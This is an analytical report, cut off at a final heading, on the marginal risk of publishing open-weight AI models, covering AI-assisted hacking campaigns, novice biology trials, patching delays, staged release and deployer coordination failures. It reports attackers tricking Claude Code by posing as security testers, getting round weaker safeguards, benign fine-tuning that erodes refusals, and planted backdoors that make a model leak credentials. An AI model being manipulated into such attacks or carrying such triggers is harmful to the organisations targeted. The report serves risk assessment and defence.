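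## What the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons shows

DeepSeek's ranking is a rough way of estimating the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement by early 2025 on judging open models this way. The risk had the developer kept the weights private is the harder term to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

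Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next two steps are to establish how much of that harm already happens without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though an incomplete study could still be right.

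They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws to be low in 2024, because attackers already had free tools for this and there was no known case of anyone successfully using an open model for it. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users had already adapted open models to depict particular people. The framework therefore doesn't always lead to a conclusion in favour of open weights. It leaves out the benefits of a release and any dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

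### How small risks add up

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that releases can each pass this test and still add up to a large risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in a given year starts at 1%, and developers approve any release that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance is 1.1% after the first release, which looks tolerable, but 3.1% after twelve and 9.8% after 24. Every release follows the rule because developers measure the increase from a level of risk that already includes the earlier releases.

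If two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can also correctly argue that its own release adds no risk, because the other model would be available anyway. Comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date would expose both problems, but it would also hold the latest publisher responsible for risk that others had created. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to establish a shared baseline.

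### Attacks using closed and open models

The best-known early case involved a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack 30 organisations that September. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to Exame's *Hackers chineses usam DeepSeek para escalar ataques cibernéticos, diz pesquisa* (2026). The hackers tricked the agent into taking part. Bengio and colleagues report that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people involved only at critical decision points. Anthropic's control over the model did not prevent the attacks, but it let the company see and describe what the attackers had done.

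In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a larger campaign that ran mostly on DeepSeek. A Chinese-linked espionage group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). They included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. The group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify, and ARTEX, a freely available harness that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents.

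Estimates of the number of victims differ widely. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop of about 140 compromised targets, but this figure includes intrusions in which the company had only moderate confidence. Nine is a safe minimum, and the higher figure may be right, though it comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

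The models mainly contributed speed and breadth. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. When one way in failed, the agents tried another. CrowdStrike's report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, concludes that this probably lets one operator attack more targets at once than they could by hand. But the techniques were familiar, and a person still gave instructions at decision points. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent keys that came from a 2022 file and had probably not been changed since.

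Kapoor and colleagues' six steps give roughly these answers for the campaign:

| Step | Vapor Panda's campaign |
|---|---|
| Threat | An experienced espionage group breaks into many organisations at once |
| Existing risk | The group has been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI for intrusions before |
| Existing defences | Updating software, changing keys after a leak and monitoring computers, all of which organisations do unevenly |
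| Added risk | More targets per operator, but no new kind of attack |
| Ease of defence | Mostly known measures, with less time to react |
| Uncertainty | Whether a closed model would have served as well, and whether the group needed published weights |

The last row matters most for the dispute over open weights. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Other attackers have combined open-weight and closed models. In July 2026 the security company Deepwatch described a campaign against government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code carried out the commands. It is unclear from news accounts of the Vapor Panda campaign whether the group ran downloaded weights or paid for a hosted service. If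 the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have cut it off, and keeping the weights private would have changed little.

Some evidence suggests that attackers care which model they use. Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around than DeepSeek's. One such group still got Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese company's network by posing as an engineer doing legitimate security tests, Exame reports. Safeguards on closed models thus seem to slow skilled attackers down without stopping them, so the marginal risk of a permissive model in their hands is mostly the effort it saves them.

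Attackers also care about price. TeamT5 had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which its researchers believed was too expensive for hackers to run. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens, 14 times the total AISI allowed in its network test. Tse and colleagues similarly expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Ordinary attackers may therefore lag further behind the frontier than the best open-weight model does, because they wait for a model that is both good enough and cheap.

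It is less clear how much AI has increased the total number of attacks. According to TeamT5, attacks by groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled since the groups began delegating work to AI. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October by the time it spoke to CyberScoop. But the state-affiliated groups may also have grown, and investigators find more attacks by AI agents once they know what traces to look for. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but was probably secondary to other causes of the rise in data theft. The case for a larger effect has since become stronger, although in late October Google's threat researchers still saw no evidence of hacking with no human involved.

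More people can now attempt such attacks, too. According to CrowdStrike, a separate ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions was probably the work of one person. Harnesses such as ARTEX are as hard to recall as model weights. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate.

### Experiments with novices in biology

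Biology has no comparable series of attacks to study, so most of the evidence comes from tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four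 hours of training in using AI beforehand. The main outcome was completing the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

Each group had about 76 people, so four succeeded with AI and five without. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial this size would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial's organiser, Active Site, adds that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures of progress. Those measures are probably related, since a person who is good at one stage tends to be good at the next. The results are therefore weaker evidence than 16 independent successes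 would be, but they still suggest a modest benefit.

The trial also differs from a real attack in ways that could make it overstate or understate the risk. Participants were given a working laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build. However, a real group could spend years on the project and recruit a trained biologist. Zhang recommends that testers state such assumptions in advance, including the attacker's knowledge, money, equipment and time. The models used in the trial are also well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

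AI has helped much more with work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did far better on written and programming tasks in biology than those with only the internet, though the study had only 10 participants on the written tasks and 47 on the programming ones. Bengio and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards also helped substantially with harmless tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind found little or no effect, but they used weaker models and had few participants. Together, the experiments suggest that a lack of practical laboratory skill now holds beginners back more than a lack of information does.

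Even a large improvement in that skill might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions, but they make sense if attackers face obstacles besides a lack of laboratory skill.

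### What it means to cross a danger threshold

In 2025, the leading developers began treating some of their models as potentially dangerous in biology. OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level to GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Models at that level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and models at the next level, "Critical", could create unprecedented ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning.

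People often overstate what the companies found by saying that such a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached the next threshold. The trial with novices can't settle whether a model could help state programmes, because those programmes employ trained people.

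Open-weight models have since caught up with some of these models in overall capability. CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a successor to the GPT-5 models that OpenAI had treated as High. I therefore think some open-weight models likely now have enough biological knowledge that a closed developer would have applied extra safeguards to them in 2025. This is the best support for the diffusion view in biology, but it is indirect, since a model can match another overall and still be weaker in biology.

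Specialised biological software, which can design molecules or predict a pathogen's properties, also complicates the baseline. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Withholding a chatbot's weights doesn't restrict access to these tools, but a chatbot or agent that can operate them makes them usable by people who previously couldn't use them.

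### Why hacking and biology differ

| | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly code and commands, which a model can produce and run itself | Partly manual work, where a model can only advise |
| Materials | Computers and an internet connection | Laboratory equipment and regulated materials |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Usually small, so the attacker tries another target | Often weeks of work, with a risk of infection or arrest |
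| Capable actors | Many, including criminal groups and some individuals | Far fewer |
| Largest plausible harm | Prolonged failure of essential services, with deaths as a result | A pandemic |

These differences affect what AI can add. Hacking already has many workers and a market. NDTV describes a Chinese start-up of about ten people that sold hacking software to at least four groups for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $44,500 to $74,000). An agent that does routine work makes all of these people more productive immediately. In biology, a model may help someone who already has training and a laboratory, or it may bring a beginner up to that level. Bengio and colleagues note that experts still disagree about which of these matters more. Helping beginners would be more alarming, because it could greatly enlarge a very small group of potential attackers.

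The word "catastrophic" is also easier to justify for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so a single success could kill millions. Most cyberattacks steal information or money, and defenders can usually repair the systems. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or electricity across a country for weeks could kill many people, but none of the campaigns described here came close. There is good evidence that AI helps people carry out cyberattacks, but much less that it makes catastrophic ones possible. The evidence that AI makes a catastrophic biological attack more likely is also weaker than the evidence that it helps with cyberattacks.

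Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in November 2026 that models' cyber ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a level where they could do harm. Tencent had just reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, which fits his warning. But the Chinese government had also proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, which gave Chinese developers another reason to be cautious.

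### The sceptics and the replies to them

The Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, argues that the greater risk is that government restrictions on open models would harm innovation and liberty. It adds that open models are also useful for defence, citing Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its systems. Cato wrongly names Claude as the attacker (the agents were OpenAI's), but Hugging Face did rely on an open-weight model for the investigation. This is a good argument that open models have benefits, but it does not show that their risks are small, since the same flexibility helps attackers.

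AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes a stronger case. It proposes permitting open models by default and restricting them only when the evidence of harm meets a minimum level of confidence. In August 2025 it argued that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". The attacks with Claude Code came the following month, so the claim no longer holds for hacking, though it still fits the laboratory trial in biology reasonably well. The article would also accept outside testing of frontier models before release if necessary.

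Sayash Kapoor, lead author of the marginal-risk framework, and Arvind Narayanan object for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful, because that depends on what the user does with the answer. A persuasive email might be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put most defences outside the model, for instance in email filters, and make society more resilient instead of trying to keep capable models scarce. Many people who hold the diffusion view would agree with that remedy, even if they expect greater danger.

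Özcan and colleagues reply to such scepticism that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but not much when such misuse is rare. If open-weight models caused one catastrophic attack per decade on average, any two-year period would still have an 82% chance of passing without one.

Waiting for confident evidence is also risky, because the first convincing evidence could be a disaster, and nobody can recall the weights once they are published. Delaying publication harms researchers and defenders who need the model, and an indefinite delay would be hard to justify on the evidence from a trial that found no significant effect. But a delay of some months while others test whether the model helps with biological weapons would do far less harm than a mistake might.

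## Whether the delay gives defenders enough time

The case for delaying publication depends on what defenders can get done in the meantime. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is a meantime at all. In their model, the performance of an AI system, *p*, depends on how much money its developer spends on training compute, *i*:

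p = f(i)

Chips get cheaper and training methods get better every year, so any fixed level of performance costs less over time (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same progress also gives every developer a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders use it to reach capabilities that nobody has had before.

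Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach at first, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A company with $100 million can reach it about two years later, and a group with $1 million needs more than six years. By then the leading developers have had a long time to learn what the capability can do and to build defences. They might, for example, use their best model to find security flaws that weaker models can't yet exploit.

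Publishing weights removes most of that wait. The group with $1 million no longer has to train anything, so it gets the capability as soon as one well-funded company catches up and publishes its weights. In hacking, that has recently taken four to seven months.

The leaders' head start can fail in other ways. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until the public is already using the model. Some dangerous tools also need little compute, so the biggest spenders would not necessarily build them first. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, for example, took about a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. And a better model doesn't always help the defender. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

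### Adapting before the capability spreads

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She agrees that terrorists with capable AI could cause a catastrophe, but argues against trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely. Governments can track frontier development because training frontier models takes enormous data centres. But a given capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to develop every year, so controls on it have to become more invasive to keep working. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land.

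Toner would use the delay for work such as retraining the people who run critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Much of this requires no AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent.

How long defenders have depends on when they can start:

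preparation time = date the capability is available without safeguards − date defenders can start work

Defenders' preparation time equals the lag only if they start on the day a closed model first has the capability. They could start earlier if testers predicted the capability, which is why Toner wants better forecasting as well as modest delays to publication. But many start later. When AISI calls the lag preparation time, it means for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems. Defenders with neither access nor advance warning may start on the same day as the attackers.

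Toner doesn't claim that the interval will always be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive together.

### How quickly people fix flaws

If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months, the share still exposed after *t* months is:

exposed share = 2^(−t/h)

If, for example, *h* = 3, about 40% of systems are still exposed after 4 months and 20% after 7, so the extra three months halve the number of targets. If defenders start two months into a 4-month lag, 63% of systems are still exposed when it ends.

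Leaving even 20% of vulnerable systems exposed may be too much, because an attacker often needs only one way in. If an organisation has ten vulnerable systems, and each has an independent 20% chance of still being exposed, there is an 89% chance that at least one is.

Real patching data suggest that three months is optimistic, at least for open-source software. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in such software and privately reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

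| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The 12% isn't a patching rate, because many of the reports were recent. But the figures do allow a rough limit. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later. With *h* = 3, only 29% would have been left. To leave 61%, *h* would have to be about 7.5 months, which changes the picture considerably:

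| Months of preparation | Share exposed if *h* = 3 | Share exposed if *h* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 69% |
| 7 | 20% | 52% |
| 12 | 6% | 33% |

Some features of the data make patching look slower than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some may describe flaws that aren't real. Anthropic can also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed duplicates before the November count, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable.

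More seriously, these figures overstate how well users are protected, because they count patches that maintainers have released, not patches that users have installed. A released patch can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into exploits.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), business customers used one of the company's public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The same update gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched. At the time of the update, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers had patches, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

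### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders time to prepare by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. The company committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

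By late May, the partners had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and OpenBSD's developers fixed it.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had patches, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that other models were just as good at finding flaws. The open-source figures support his first point. Withholding details is normal before a flaw is patched, but it prevents outsiders from checking the totals. His last point would matter most, because restricting Mythos Preview would achieve little if attackers could find the same flaws with other models. Mozilla's experience counts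 against this point, though the comparison involves two different versions of Firefox.

The first group of partners also left out many of the organisations whose failure would hurt people most. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water, healthcare and communications had not been well represented. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, some of them in those industries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools. In October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

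An organisation without access to Mythos Preview still benefits when a partner fixes software it uses. A hospital, for example, gets Microsoft's patches. But nobody has searched the hospital's own booking system for vulnerabilities on its behalf, or checked how its network is set up.

Open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview on some tasks but not others. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by mid-August, four months after Mythos Preview, so a water company that joined in June had about ten weeks before an open-weight model had that skill. Attacking a whole network is harder. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network in six of ten attempts and a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. In July, Kimi K3 completed the company network in one of ten attempts.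 No published test appears to show an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on both networks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Meanwhile, the most capable models have become better at breaking into networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Defenders therefore have to prepare for attacks at this level while most of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic reported in the first round still have no known patch.

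### The dispute over who benefits from open weights

The launch of Kimi K3 in July started a public argument about this. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the US government was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation. The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counts 235 companies that had signed by early August, including OpenAI, which had not signed at first.

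The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. But they argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that many teams with open models can find and fix more flaws than a few companies can, and warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Hugging Face's experience that same month supports them. Safeguards on American models had led it to use an open-weight model to investigate its own breach. A filter can't easily distinguish an investigator studying malicious code from an attacker writing it, and a company can't wait for special access to be approved during a break-in. The open-weight model was well behind the best closed ones, but it was good enough for the job. However, Hugging Face was analysing an attack that had already happened,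 so its experience is weaker evidence on whether open models help defenders close holes before attackers find them.

Anthropic refused to sign the letter. In a statement three days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He was most worried about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

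He was less concerned about misuse than about an authoritarian government, above all China's, which might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argued that publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger, and that the worst case might be a model that a government trains in secret. He therefore gave priority to restricting chip sales and large-scale distillation. Both measures could also lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese developers to catch up.

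Both sides had money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run their own models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business.

Much of the disagreement about defence is about who gets a capability first. The letter is right that once attackers can download a model, a hospital is better off having it too. But when a new capability is first published, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Attackers can start using it at once, while defenders still have to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Restricted access gives a head start, but only to the defenders who are let in. A staged release can combine that head start with open publication, as long as vetted defenders get the hosted version some months before the developer publishes the weights.

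### Which harms a few months can reduce

A delay of four to seven months helps defend against cyberattacks on software, such as web browsers, whose makers can fix flaws quickly and update users automatically. It is too short for equipment that hospitals and factories rarely update, so they would do better to use the time to add protections that work even when a flaw remains unfixed. Anthropic's May update recommends safer default settings, detailed logs and a second proof of identity at login. Organisations can start on these without access to a frontier model. Defenders may come out ahead in the longer run because developers can search new software for flaws before releasing it, but this won't protect the old software in use today.

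For biological weapons, a few months is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. If that takes two years, a 7-month delay covers less than a third of it. Nobody has measured the lag as carefully in biology as in hacking, and the weak results of the trial with novices suggest there may be more time than the models' knowledge alone would imply. But governments can start preparing before a dangerous model exists. Toner thought OpenAI had already given the warning when it wrote of Deep Research, a system released in early 2025, that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks also protect against natural outbreaks or attackers without AI, so they would be useful even if the forecast is wrong.

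The delay before publication does not protect against a loss of control that begins inside a leading company. Toner excludes this risk from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. If people regain control after a first incident and the company tells others what happened, the delay gives everyone else a few months to learn from it.

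## Accidents and coordination failures among many independent deployers

Lessons from an incident at a leading company help only the people who hear about them and act on them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of firms, public bodies and individuals who deploy the model need those lessons too, and accidents and coordination failures can happen even if all of them mean well.

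Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI agent to manage prescriptions, and each hospital has a 1% chance of a serious error this year. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error in at least one hospital is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Now suppose all 100 use the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance that a flaw in that model shows up this year. The chance of any failure falls to 1%, but all 100 would fail together. The table adds a case in between, where the hospitals are split evenly among five unrelated models.

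| | Independent errors | Five models, 20 hospitals each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals that fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that more than half fail together | Practically zero | About 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

The average is the same in all three cases, but the problems need different remedies. A hospital that fails alone can send patients to its neighbours, and its staff can lower the risk by being more careful. If every hospital fails, the neighbours can't help, and a careful hospital is safer only if its checks catch a flaw that everyone else missed. Publishing weights can add to both problems, because more people make their own mistakes and more of them run copies of the same model.

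### When one optimist is enough

Some actions affect everyone but can be taken by one person alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when several people could take such an action and all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates how good the action would be and acts if the estimate is positive. Someone therefore acts whenever the highest estimate is positive, and that estimate is probably too high. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

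If the step is actually harmful, and each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of judging it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of the paper's examples, the errors in people's estimates of a step's value follow a bell curve, and the step is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors. Each person then has a 16% chance (*p*) of misjudging the step as beneficial and taking it. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 79% with nine and 97% with 20, although nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

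Publishing weights fits this theoretical model well. If nine companies each had an equally dangerous AI model and one published its weights, the other eight would achieve little by withholding theirs. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Under DeepSeek's relative tiers, the first release would also make the next one easier to approve. Unlike the companies in the theoretical model, real companies profit from publishing, which makes a mistaken release more likely. But they also read many of the same test results, so their errors aren't independent. If all nine always made the same error, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16%.

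Deploying a risky agent usually fits this pattern less well, because one careless firm harms a limited number of people and can switch its agent off. If 1,000 firms consider an agent that does more harm than good, and 16% misjudge it as beneficial, about 160 will deploy it, and the harm will grow with the number of deployments. The most optimistic firm decides the outcome for everyone only if a single deployment could do enormous damage, for example because the agent can spread to other people's machines.

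Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies, such as having each person demand a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it, or having everyone able to act vote and accept the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines. National laws can also help, but if companies in several countries can take the step, those in the most permissive country can still go ahead.

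The main objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, cites the original paper's concession that past societies might not have done better with more conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that earlier societies may have discouraged dissent so strongly that some excess of it did good.

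Open weights have brought benefits of this kind too. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. But the worry about open weights is closer to the paper's example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Nobody has been able to reverse that release. The case for consulting others before releasing a model is therefore much stronger when the model has dangerous capabilities than when it is an ordinary one.

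### Harmless changes that weaken safeguards

Deployers often adapt a model before they use it. A bank might fine-tune (retrain) one on examples of its customers' questions. Even if every example is harmless, fine-tuning can undo some of the model's refusal training.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, every version tested complied with more than 52% of a standard set of harmful requests, even when the examples were chosen to conflict least with the safety training. Some had complied with none before. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar decline in safety in two older models after training on mathematics problems, computer code and short texts labelled by sentiment.

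Models that people share publicly seem to lose less safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public models derived from two small ones, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The eight Llama models scored an average of 4.9 percentage points lower on safety than Meta's instruction-trained version, but one of the eight was the raw model from before that training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from 14 points worse to 6 points better, and the Qwen models showed no average loss. The sample isn't a clean measure of accidents, because it includes some models that people had deliberately made less safe. All of these models are tiny compared with Kimi K3.

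These tests measure how a model answers harmful requests. They don't measure whether an agent will delete the wrong patient's records, and a model that reliably refuses harmful requests could still make that mistake. Weaker refusals matter more when an agent reads messages from strangers, because it may follow a harmful instruction in an email.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune models don't know that this can make the models less safe. They also found that safety scores varied a surprising amount with trivial changes to the experimental procedure, so a firm that tests only once could get a reassuring result by luck.

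The original developer's test results don't establish that a modified model is safe. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes attaching a notice to each model that its safety results apply only to that exact version. Anyone who modifies the model would have to test it again.

### Shared flaws and altered copies

Since few organisations can afford to train a leading model, most deployers build on somebody else's. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that many agents will therefore share the same weaknesses. Han and Takahashi found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face labelled as derivatives of just four small models. Even models from different developers can share flaws, because their training data overlap and some are trained on other models' outputs. So five unrelated models,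 like those in the hospital example, may be hard to find.

Someone can also add a flaw after the original developer has finished. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, and a single person along the way can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model using only a public dataset and a rented chip. When the researchers ran the model in a programming tool, the trigger made it reveal the project's credentials. Another team planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

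Both were demonstrations. In a real case, the person who planted the backdoor would intend the harm, but the firms running the model would not. Their failures would also be correlated, because one person could trigger the backdoor in many copies on the same day.

Ordinary testing is a poor defence because the tester doesn't know the trigger. In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that firms first check a file's cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the one the developer published. This check can't detect a flaw that was already in the original.

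### Fixes and warnings that do not arrive

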